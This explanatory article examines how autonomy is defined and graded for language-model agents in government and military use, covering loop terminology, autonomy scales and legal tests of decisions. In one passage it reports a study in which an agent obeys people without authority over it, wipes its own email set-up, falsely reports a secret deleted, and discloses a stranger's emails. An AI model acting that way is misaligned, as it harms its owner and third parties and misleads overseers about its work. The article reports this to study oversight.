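# How autonomy in language model decisions is defined and assessed in government and military use

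## Background: what language models do in government and armed forces

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces text in response, such as an answer, a summary, a plan or computer code. Its developers first train it to predict the next word fragment across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are all built on such models. Civil servants use them to summarise files and answer enquiries, and armed forces use them to sift intelligence and plan operations. In this setting, autonomy means how much of a task the system carries out without a person approving the steps. It depends on both the model and how an institution sets it up.

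### From model to agent

On its own, a language model takes a passage of text and produces a continuation. The output has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take several actions in a row towards a goal. A tool is a function in other software, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command. The developer gives the model a list of tools together with the task. When the model outputs a request to use one of them, a surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and feeds all of it back to the model for its next output. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit that its operator set.

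Most agents also have some form of memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, built on an open-source program called OpenClaw. Each agent's instructions, user profile and long-term notes were stored in ordinary text files, and the program inserted the main files into the model's input at every turn. The agent could edit those files, including its own operating instructions. The program also started a turn every thirty minutes, prompting the agent to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention, so the agent could act when nobody had written to it.

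The same model can answer a question in one deployment and carry out a task in another, depending on which systems it is connected to. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a benefit claimant's file is complete. In a chat window, the model produces a paragraph saying that a payslip is missing, and the caseworker writes to the claimant. If the model is connected to the case system and outgoing mail, it can find the gap and send the letter itself.

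The word "agent" is used more loosely in practice than this definition suggests. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition among researchers. Companies also differ: OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Official counts of agents should therefore be interpreted carefully. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced that users of its official AI platform, GenAI.mil, had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Four months later, an unnamed US official with access to the platform told a reporter that they could not build agents on it, connect other software to it or use it in an inbox. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent,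 2026), the official says that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. One person's experience does not refute the department's figure, because access may differ between offices, or the department may count much simpler systems as agents than ones that act in an inbox.

### What the systems produce, and what people do next

The department runs commercial models on classified networks as well as on GenAI.mil. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes in areas including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the classified networks. It draws on contract documents that Biddle's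 outlet, The Intercept, sued to obtain. The May 2026 announcement covered agreements with eight companies for networks at Impact Level 6, which is for secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026), and at a semi-official Level 7.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as uses of Claude in February 2026. The Department of War began replacing Claude after a dispute over contract terms. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other models, according to an estimate by its research chief, Emil Michael.

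Much of the planning and analysis runs through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the government owns and the company Palantir developed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as combining intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts to use in making decisions. Marines also use it for office work, and now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. Defence officials say that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These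 are the department's own figures for the whole platform. Michael told reporters that the models its users work with now include ChatGPT and Grok, but Maven also handles imagery, so nobody can work out the language models' share from the target counts.

The Central Intelligence Agency plans to use AI to help analysts produce written assessments. In an April 2026 speech reported by Defense One (2026), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that AI "coworkers" in the agency's analysis platforms would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. He said that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking and, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, that humans would keep the important decisions. Ellis also disclosed that the agency had already used AI to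 produce a report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the first with no human involvement in the writing. That description covers only the drafting. It doesn't establish who chose the question, who checked the text or who could act on it, which matter more for judging autonomy.

In an October 2026 memorandum, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed to manage sensitive information. The trial is to start within six months. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, the first rulings on whether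 a piece of information needs protection and how much. Until now, several hundred specially designated officials have made those rulings. The Air Force blames the manual process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and reports a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models ACME would use, so it is unclear whether the system uses a language model. The official's role matters more than the type of model. If a designated official must sign each ruling, ACME is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. If its rulings stand unless someone objects, ACME does the classifying itself. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could correct a good deal of human mislabelling, and that most of the information is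 probably not very sensitive. He worried that the system might also misclassify information faster, and that no one would catch the errors.

For civil administration, the best public record is the inventory of AI uses that US agencies must publish under several laws and executive instructions, as GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) explains. The April 2026 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier. About half, 1,818, are in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), which names summarisation and chatbot services among the types. In summarisation, the model shortens a document or file, and an official reads the summary before acting, sometimes without checking the original. A chatbot's answer usually goes straight to the person who asked. If that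 person is a member of the public, no official sees the answer before they rely on it, so in this respect the chatbot is less supervised than a model that drafts intelligence reports.

The inventory is limited evidence because it counts every kind of AI, including predictive statistics that involve no language model, and because agencies describe their own uses. Several agencies changed their entries around an April 2026 deadline for "high-impact" uses to follow minimum risk-management practices, and FedScoop found that some had removed the high-impact label.

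### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases recur in nearly every discussion of these systems. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can approve or stop the action. Amodei uses the last phrase for fully autonomous weapons, which he says "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets.

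Phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position relative to a particular action, so they mean little until the action is named. The agents that Shapira and colleagues set up answered routine emails without asking and passed suspicious ones to their owners, so the owners were out of the loop for the first kind and in the loop for the second. Timing matters too. A supervisor who reads the log the next morning may learn a great deal, but was still out of the loop for an email sent overnight.

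### Two sequences

Listing the steps of the work makes it easier to name the action. Armed forces and agencies divide and label them differently, but a simple version of each sequence has six steps.

| Military targeting | What happens | Administrative decision | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or reports turn up something of possible military interest | Collect facts | An official gathers the application, records and evidence |
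| Identify | Analysts establish what it is | Assess | The official compares the facts with the legal conditions |
| Select | Staff choose it from the candidates and match it to a weapon | Propose | The official drafts an outcome with reasons |
| Approve | A commander authorises the attack | Decide | Someone with legal authority adopts, changes or rejects the draft |
| Strike | Forces carry out the attack | Notify | The agency tells the person the result and how to challenge it |
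| Assess | Staff judge the effect and whether to strike again | Review | Another official, or a court, examines the decision afresh |

The formal decision is in the fourth row, and most of the uses described above belong in the rows before it. Sorting millions of pages a day is part of finding and identifying, summarizing a claimant's file is part of collecting facts, and a draft key judgment is close to a proposal. A rule that a human must approve the fourth step therefore still allows a lot of automation in the first three, which determine what the approver sees.

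Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. This gives an idea of how many targets pass through the approval step in a modern campaign. Each approval may have taken longer than four minutes, since many people can work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the list long before.

The bottom rows match less well. A review can restore a benefit that an agency wrongly refused, though often late and with some harm to the claimant, whereas an assessment showing that a strike hit the wrong target can only change later strikes.

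### Capability, permitted autonomy and exercised autonomy

Research on agents often treats autonomy as a property of the system. Lassiter and Bent, for example, describe it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. An institution that is accountable for what a system does needs to distinguish capability, permitted autonomy and exercised autonomy. Capability is what the system is able to do without help. Permitted autonomy is what it is authorised to do without asking a person. Exercised autonomy is what it does without a person's approval, whether authorised or not. Assessors can measure capability with a test and may find permitted autonomy stated in a policy or contract, but they need records of the system in operation to determine exercised autonomy.

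An agent in *Agents of Chaos*, which the researchers named Ash, illustrates how much an agent's capability, permissions and authority can differ. Ash had an email account and could read and send mail and run commands on its own virtual machine, but it had no tool for deleting a message, and setting up email for the agents had taken a lot of human help. Its technical permissions were wide because the team placed no restrictions on the agents' use of tools. But only its owner, the researcher who controlled its set-up, had authority over it.

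People other than the owner still got the agent, Ash, to do a good deal for them. One researcher emailed Ash a secret and then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for this, so it proposed resetting the whole account, asked for confirmation, received it twice, and wiped its local email set-up, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret had been deleted, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. A second researcher claimed urgency and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. In the first case, a log might record a human in the loop because a person approved the action beforehand, even though that person had no authority to do so.

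Agents can also act with less autonomy than they are given. When told to work autonomously, the agent Ash mostly asked for detailed instructions, and the agents in general rarely used the scheduling functions that would have let them continue alone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that faults in those functions may partly explain this. In their two-week laboratory exercise, twenty researchers tried to break early-stage software. They were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. No government had deployed these agents, but a ministry that connects a model to its mail will have the same components: a system that can take certain actions, a rule about which of them it may take unasked, and a mailbox through which anyone can write to it.

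## When a decision is the model's and when it is a human's

A decision is a choice among options that settles what will be done. For example, an agency that receives a disability claim can grant it, refuse it or ask for more evidence. An output is anything a system produces, such as a score or a paragraph. A recommendation is an output that proposes one option to a person who still has to choose. Carrying out a decision is the work that follows without a further choice, such as posting the letter or stopping the payment.

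When a language model writes "refuse this claim" in a test file, the words are only an output. They are a recommendation if they go to an official who can still grant the claim, and a decision if the case system turns them into a refusal letter without anyone reviewing them. Calling this the model's decision means that its output determined the result without a person deciding, and does not imply that the model has intentions.

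Australian judges have used a two-part definition of a decision. In a 1999 refugee case, Justice Finn held that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then making it final by an overt act. A tribunal member had signed his ruling and handed it to registry staff, and further arguments from the applicant's adviser arrived later that day. Finn held that the member had already decided, and that sealing and sending the copies only carried out the decision.

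The mental part of that definition was at issue in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer keyed some details into a bulk letter template and had the letter sent without reading it. The letter said the office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43. The taxpayer's bank relied on the letter to lend him money and he paid, but the tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel anything. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They thought the natural reading of the letter favoured the taxpayer, but that there was no decision because the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, writing that an agency could not disown what looked to outsiders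 like a decision on the ground that its officer's thoughts differed from the letter. He added that the legal idea of a decision has to allow for automated systems that work without human mental input.

The case involved a template, not AI, but an official who sends a model's letter unread is in much the same position as that officer. On the majority's reasoning, the recipient may be unable to rely on the letter. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a more flexible reading of "decision". Kerr's view fits the definition used here better, because a letter can settle what happens to someone even if nobody thought about its contents. The majority's question is still worth asking because the answer shows whether any person made the choice.

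### The disability claims case

Suppose a language model assesses 1,000 disability claims and proposes 300 refusals. An official with the legal power to decide reviews the 300 in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, an average of 90 seconds each. The official reverses 6 and signs the rest, so 294 people receive refusals. Suppose also that experienced officers working without the model would have refused 250 of those 294 claims and granted the other 44.

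There are four plausible tests of who decided, and they give different answers.

| Test | The 294 refusals | The 6 reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the legal authority? | The official | The official |
| Who could have stopped the action? | The official on paper, with 90 seconds for each | The official |
| Would the outcome have differed without the model, or without the human? | The model made the difference in 44; for 250, perhaps neither did | The official made the difference |
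| Whose reasons justify the result? | It depends on what the official read and weighed | The official's |

Legal authority is the easiest to establish, although statutes differ in how they assign it. It gives each claimant an office to appeal against and stops an agency from blaming its software. But an official has the same legal authority whether they studied every file or none. The tax officer in *Pintarich* did not know he had the power to cancel the interest, because he believed that anything above A$75,000 had to go to a more senior colleague. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) distinguishes formal authority from the informal authority that a system gains when its users think it more competent than they are. An official who assumes that the model knows the medical rules better may have the power to decide but hardly use it. Legislation can also attribute a program's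 output to an agency, as Australia's business names law does. The legal test then identifies the agency but does not show how the decision was made.

Under the second test, a decision belongs to whoever could have stopped the action. A person who had no way to prevent a refusal did not decide on it, whatever is written on the form. The power to stop something also has to work in practice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes a system's diagnosis. The doctor must be able to change it, and the revised result must take effect. Our official had that power over each claim and used it six times, but could not have used it well on all 300, since nobody can read a thick medical file in 90 seconds. The test also picks out too many people. The official's manager could have halted the batch, and so could the technician who runs the servers, but it would be odd to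 say that the technician refused 294 claims.

The outcome test compares what happened with what would have happened if the model or the human had been missing. Without the model, 44 of the refused claimants would have received their benefit. Without the human, only 6 outcomes would change if the model's proposals took effect automatically, but there would be no refusals if every decision still needed a signature. The other 250 claimants would be refused whether the agency dropped the model or let its proposals take effect automatically, so the test may wrongly imply that neither the model nor the official decided, even though something settled those claims. The test is still useful for identifying reviewers who make no difference to outcomes, and an agency can apply it to a whole caseload by having officials decide a sample without the model. It can't give a sure answer for any one claimant,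 because nobody observes what would have happened to that person.

Justification matters most to the person refused. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes cognitive delegation, where a person hands over a judgment about what is true, from executive delegation, where a person hands over a choice about what to do. The official seems to have delegated only the judgment, since the official still issues the refusal after the model assesses the claimant. But if the law excludes anyone who can walk 200 metres unaided, an official who accepts the model's finding that a claimant can do so has almost nothing left to decide.

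American courts met the same difficulty with human assistants in a long dispute over hearings before the Secretary of Agriculture. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the officer who makes the determinations must consider and appraise the evidence behind them, though competent subordinates may sift and analyse it first. According to the court's report of the case, the government had objected that this duty would make the statute unworkable in practice. An official with 300 files to clear in a day might object for the same reason. When the dispute returned to the court, counsel for the appellants argued that subordinates could not choose between conflicting inferences and had to present them fairly, according to the later report. This was an argument and not a ruling, but it shows what to look for in a model's summary. If the summary omits the one medical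 letter that supports the claimant, the official will not know there was a choice to make.

If an official who refuses a claim has read the file and could defend the refusal, the reasons are the official's, even if the model found them first. Otherwise, the official's only reason is that the model is usually right, which is a reason to trust the system but is not based on the claimant's case. Grant et al. argue that decision-makers are often morally obliged not to base their treatment of people on the outputs of "black box" systems, whose workings even experts cannot explain. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites tenant-screening products that reject applicants without giving the property manager the details needed to judge them independently.

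However, reasons are easy to supply afterwards. A language model can write a fluent justification for either granting or refusing the same claim, and an official can adopt it without having relied on it to decide. A well-reasoned letter is therefore weak evidence that anyone weighed the case. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that where a judge or doctor already owes something to the person concerned, handing the decision to AI risks degrading that person's dignity, even if the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. If officials owe claimants something similar, her argument covers the 250 people whom unaided officers would also have refused. Using the model cost them no money, but it may have meant that no responsible person considered their claims.

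Authority and the power to stop an action mostly show who was in a position to decide, and a person can have both without making the decision. One workable account is that a decision is a person's if they settled the question for reasons they could give and could have settled it the other way. If the model's output settled the question and no person meets these conditions, the decision was the model's, even if a person signed it.

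The six reversals are then clearly the official's decisions. The official may have judged some of the 294 refusals and merely signed others. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is 2 per cent here. It cannot be used to tell the two groups of refusals apart, because a rate this low is consistent with both careful checking of good proposals and no checking at all.

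The agency remains responsible even for those refusals that count as the model's decisions. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* notes that if an army deploys an autonomous weapon among civilians and it kills some of them, the fault presumably lies with the army and not with the programmers. The paper also denies that today's autonomous systems have moral obligations in the sense that people do. A model can therefore decide a claim even though it cannot be held responsible for the decision.

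### Are automated decisions human decisions made in advance?

This account assumes that a machine can decide something that no person has decided. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), rejects that assumption for weapons. The post came out of a March 2018 roundtable, and the ICRC does not treat posts on the blog as its official position. It argues that people write the software in a weapon's control system and that this software determines when the weapon attacks, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon still relies on a human decision. People defined the decision process earlier and the machine executes it, whereas with an ordinary weapon somebody makes the decision at the time. The commander's own choice may become broader, more like a policy than the selection of a target, but it remains a human choice.

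This argument is strong for fixed rules. Machine Learning for Science (2021) gives the example of someone who decides to take an umbrella whenever a weather site forecasts more than a 30 per cent chance of rain, and then checks the forecast on a phone each morning. The person made the decision when they adopted the rule, and the phone only supplies a number. The same is true of a rule that makes anyone with an income above a set limit ineligible for a benefit. Its designers can't list every future applicant, but anyone with the rule and the facts can work out the result before the computer does, and can complain to whoever set the limit.

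Some weapons come close to this. McFarland (2020), in *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?*, points to the defensive systems that have for decades detected and fired on incoming missiles automatically. People who switch one on know fairly precisely what it will shoot at. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, considers looser arrangements, in which people decide on an attack without specifying when and where force will fall. The system compares sensor data with target profiles that people encoded beforehand. Whoever chose the profile decided what kind of thing the weapon may strike, but did not decide whether a particular vehicle on a particular road was of that kind.

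Language models weaken the argument much more. *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), on automation in Australian government, separates pre-programmed rules from machine learning, which draws patterns from past data. Language models are the second kind. Their developers wrote the training program and chose the text, but nobody wrote a rule for refusing disability claims. A refusal comes from billions of numerical values that no one set by hand. The designers can't list the model's outputs or use a rule to work out its output for a new file, so in practice they have to run the model to find out.

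Running it once may not be enough either. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding program usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same borderline claim, submitted ten times, might produce seven refusals and three grants. It is hard to say which result the designers decided on in advance. An agency can have the program always pick the most likely fragment, which removes most of the variation, but still nobody can foresee the answer.

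Readers raised a version of this problem under the ICRC post. One could not see how programmers kept control of a weapon after it had learned something new. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the result. This left open whether they must anticipate each new behaviour or only keep it within acceptable limits. Another reader questioned whether a programmer's design choices count as a later assessment that a particular object is a military objective. I find no good answer in the post, and the question applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model whose developers may never have considered disability law.

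A better defence of the argument is that an official who sets a model's goal and limits has delegated knowingly, even without foreseeing what the model will choose. People often delegate to others whose choices they can't predict. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), company owners give managers control because managers can adapt to unexpected events in a way that rigid, pre-programmed decisions can't. Legislatures also delegate to expert agencies, within legal limits that *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes as sharp. So the official can't use the fact that the model's answer was unexpected as an excuse.

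This defence shows that a human decided to delegate, but not that a human decided each result. Owners appoint a manager so that they don't have to make every purchase themselves. If the manager buys the wrong materials, the owners answer for having appointed the manager, but the manager made the purchase. A model can't be called to account as a manager can, which is a reason to expect more of the person who delegates to it.

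According to *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, a person indirectly controls a system's actions only to the extent that there is a reasonable guarantee that those actions merely implement the person's will. The person must also realise that handing over cognitive tasks changes what they come to believe. If a program applies an income limit, an agency can get such a guarantee by checking the code against the rule. With a language model, the agency has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, and the official who signs should know what those tests cover.

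### Forty steps after one approval

The difference between deciding to delegate and deciding each result matters more when a model acts as an agent. In another invented case, an official tells an agent to clear a backlog of incomplete disability claims by the end of the month. The official approves only that goal, and the agent takes 40 steps. In 36 of them, it searches the case system, opens files, lists missing documents and sends reminders. In the other four, it sets a seven-day deadline for replies, treats unreadable medical certificates as missing, chooses email over post, and closes 12 files when no reply comes.

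The official had authority over the backlog and could have stopped the agent at any point, given a log and the time to watch it. But the official can explain only why the backlog had to be cleared. Nobody can give a person's reason for setting seven days instead of thirty, or say that a person considered whether the 12 claimants read their email. On the account above, the goal was the official's decision and the 36 routine steps carried it out. The other four steps settled questions that the official had left open, so those decisions were the model's. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to measure autonomy, because a single step that closes a file may involve more autonomy than forty searches.

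The official could have kept the 12 closures in human hands by telling the agent to close no file without asking. Setting a fixed thirty-day deadline would have settled the matter in advance, as a rule does. If the official knew the agent could close files and said nothing, allowing closures was a human decision, even though choosing those 12 files was not.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Separating Capability from Permission* that in this kind of arrangement, people set goals, success criteria and limits at the start and do not approve individual actions. Failures then come more often from faulty design or specification than from mistakes in execution. The authors, who work at ExxonMobil, chose a more cautious arrangement for an agent that finds and repairs gaps in the company's data. They judged the agent technically capable of pursuing a goal unsupervised, but a human supervisor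 approves its consequential actions because a bad repair could corrupt other systems.

They also kept each component's reasoning chain to about three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer ones. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a four-step run has no errors about 96 per cent of the time and a 40-step run only about 67 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. Even so, an official who would trust the agent with any single step has much less reason to trust it with a long run.

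The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested in their laboratory could carry out defined sub-tasks such as sending email, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. An agency that wants a person to decide on closures therefore has to build the approval into the system before the run begins, rather than rely on the agent to pause.

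## Scales that grade autonomy

An agency that wants approvals built into an agent has to specify which actions need approval. Engineers have used numbered scales to specify such requirements since the 1970s. Most scales run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, but they use different criteria for the levels in between, so the same arrangement can be level 3 on one scale and level 4 on another.

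### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines. It describes how a person and a computer share a single decision. Later authors usually give the levels in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
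| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop. At level 6 the human is on the loop, and from level 7 up the human learns of an action afterwards, if at all.

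The scale barely covers the work that comes before the choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) observes that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each gets its own grade, from fully manual to fully automatic. Designers are meant to set the grades mainly by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

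Suppose a language model proposes refusals of disability claims at two agencies, and an official must approve each one. Both agencies are at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The official at the first agency reads the whole file, while the official at the second sees only three documents that the model picks. The ten-level scale doesn't record this difference, but under the four-function model the second agency gets a much higher grade for gathering information.

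### Scales for language model agents

Newer scales grade tools that take many steps towards a goal. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Autonomy in this sense does not depend on capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

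| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans the work | Calls on the agent or approves its actions |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Gives feedback and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
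| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approves those actions and can set the conditions for asking |
| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the log and has an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent with the same model and tools would handle one request at each of five levels of autonomy. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3, it drafts a plan and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts the user only for things such as login details and approval of the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. The example shows how developers could vary an agent's autonomy without changing its capability, though the paper does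 not test working versions of the five levels.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy differently, as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It grades agents on autonomy and three other dimensions: efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). The four grades make up the agent's "agentic profile". This profile can distinguish a tool that corrects postcodes unasked from one that stops benefit payments unasked, which a grade for autonomy alone might not. Nature published the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

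The autonomy dimension adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 0, the system can do only what its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates. Lassiter and Bent describe the other levels in their compendium. A level 1 system automates a single task, and a level 2 system automates several while the principal stays ready to take over. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At level 4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5, it does everything without oversight.

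Zheng and colleagues grade permission and capability separately. Their Allowed Autonomy Levels run from A1 to A5:

- A1: the agent carries out a single, limited task when a person calls on it.
- A2: it gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- A3: it acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some way of limiting the harm.
- A4: it pursues a goal within limits set in advance, and nobody approves individual actions.
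- A5: the organisation sets policies and delegates the decisions themselves.

A parallel scale, C1 to C5, grades what the system can do. Reviewers grade capability first, and the result caps the permission, so a C3 system can have at most A3. If the risk at that permission is unacceptable, they choose a lower one, and if it is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. ExxonMobil's data-repair agent is C4 but has permission only for A3. A second tool at the company helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is C3 but may only advise (A2), because engineers cannot check its findings against an independent record, and wrongly sized equipment is hard to correct once it is in a well.

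The cap works less well for simple software. A program that stops a payment whenever recorded income passes a limit does almost no reasoning, so on a strict reading it is C1 and can have no more than A1. Yet agencies have long let such programs act alone. Capability should limit what an agency entrusts to a system, but a system with low capability can still have significant power.

Lassiter and Bent compare these scales by what determines the grade, which is the agent's performance of tasks for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and the user's role for Feng and colleagues. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues uses the agent's role instead, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The two role scales are easy to confuse because the "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of the Morris scale but the human at level 3 of the Feng scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development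 (OECD) has a simpler scale with four grades: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement.

The compendium groups Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with evaluations that rely on capability, which is only partly fair because their levels also describe how closely the principal must stay engaged. The Feng scale and the Allowed Autonomy Levels come closer to grading permitted autonomy. None of the scales by itself measures exercised autonomy, which an assessor might measure by counting how often a supervisor has to step in.

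### One tool on three scales

Suppose a benefits agency connects a language model to its claimant mailbox and case records. For each message, the tool looks up the file and drafts a reply. It sends the reply without approval unless the reply refuses something or states a sum of money, in which case it holds the draft for an official to approve. On a typical day it sends 450 replies without approval and holds 50. Officials read a sample of the sent replies the next morning and write to anyone who received a wrong answer.

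| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng) | 4, approver | An official is involved only in replies that the agency has marked as consequential |
| Agent's performance of tasks (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 3, intermediate | The tool does most of the work but relies on an official for critical determinations |
| Permission (Allowed Autonomy Level) | A3 if next-morning corrections limit the harm enough, otherwise A4 | Nobody can recall a sent email, so the grade depends on what the agency does about mistakes |

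In the first grade, the official is the user. But Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services, which here could be the claimant who wrote in. The claimant can't approve a draft, inspect the log or switch the tool off, and so has less control than even the observer at level 5. The scale fits assistants that work for the person instructing them, but fits less well when an agency uses an agent on members of the public. Anyone grading a government tool should therefore state whose role the grade describes.

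The second grade depends on what counts as the whole job. The tool is level 3 if the job is answering mail, because it does most of that work. But if the job is taking a disability claim from application to payment, answering mail is one automated task among many and the tool is closer to level 1. A supplier could choose whichever definition helped it sell the tool. The grade would also rise if an assessor scored what the tool could do without the hold, since it already drafts the refusals.

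The permission grade depends most on the agency's own procedures. A correction the next morning may be soon enough for a claimant wrongly told that a payslip had not arrived, but it is too late for one wrongly told on Monday evening that she need not attend an assessment at nine on Tuesday. If the agency can't limit that kind of harm, the tool is operating at A4. The agency then has to justify A4, hold back more kinds of reply, or return the tool to A2, where the model drafts replies and officials send them all.

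A change can affect a tool's grade on one scale without affecting the others. If the agency stopped its morning checks, the tool would move from A3 to A4, but its grades on the other two scales would stay the same. If the agency installed a better model under the same rules, the capability grade might rise, but the official's role and the tool's permission would not change.

Level numbers are also not interchangeable between scales. ExxonMobil's data-repair agent is A3, but a supervisor who approves its consequential actions has roughly the same role as an approver at Feng's level 4. A contract that calls for "level 3 autonomy" without naming a scale could therefore allow quite different things.

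### What a single number leaves out

Even on a named scale, no single level or average can describe the reply tool's autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the tool is at level 5 for the 50 replies it holds for approval and at level 8 for the 450 it sends automatically, assuming officials can look those up. The level can also change within one conversation. A claimant who asks whether a form has arrived gets an automatic answer, but if she then asks how much she will receive, an official has to approve the reply.

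The number also does not show which functions the tool has taken over. The tool gathers the facts by itself for all 500 replies, including the 50 that an official approves. If it overlooks a document, the official may approve a wrong refusal that looks well supported.

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticizes the use of levels of autonomy in designing drones and other unmanned vehicles. The report comes from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense and whose conclusions are not official policy. After reviewing many studies funded by the Department of Defense, the task force found the levels "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and called them counter-productive. Its main objections were that levels drew attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator worked together, and that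 they wrongly implied designers could build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission. In practice, several functions run at once, some with a human in the loop and others delegated, so a system can be at more than one level at the same time.

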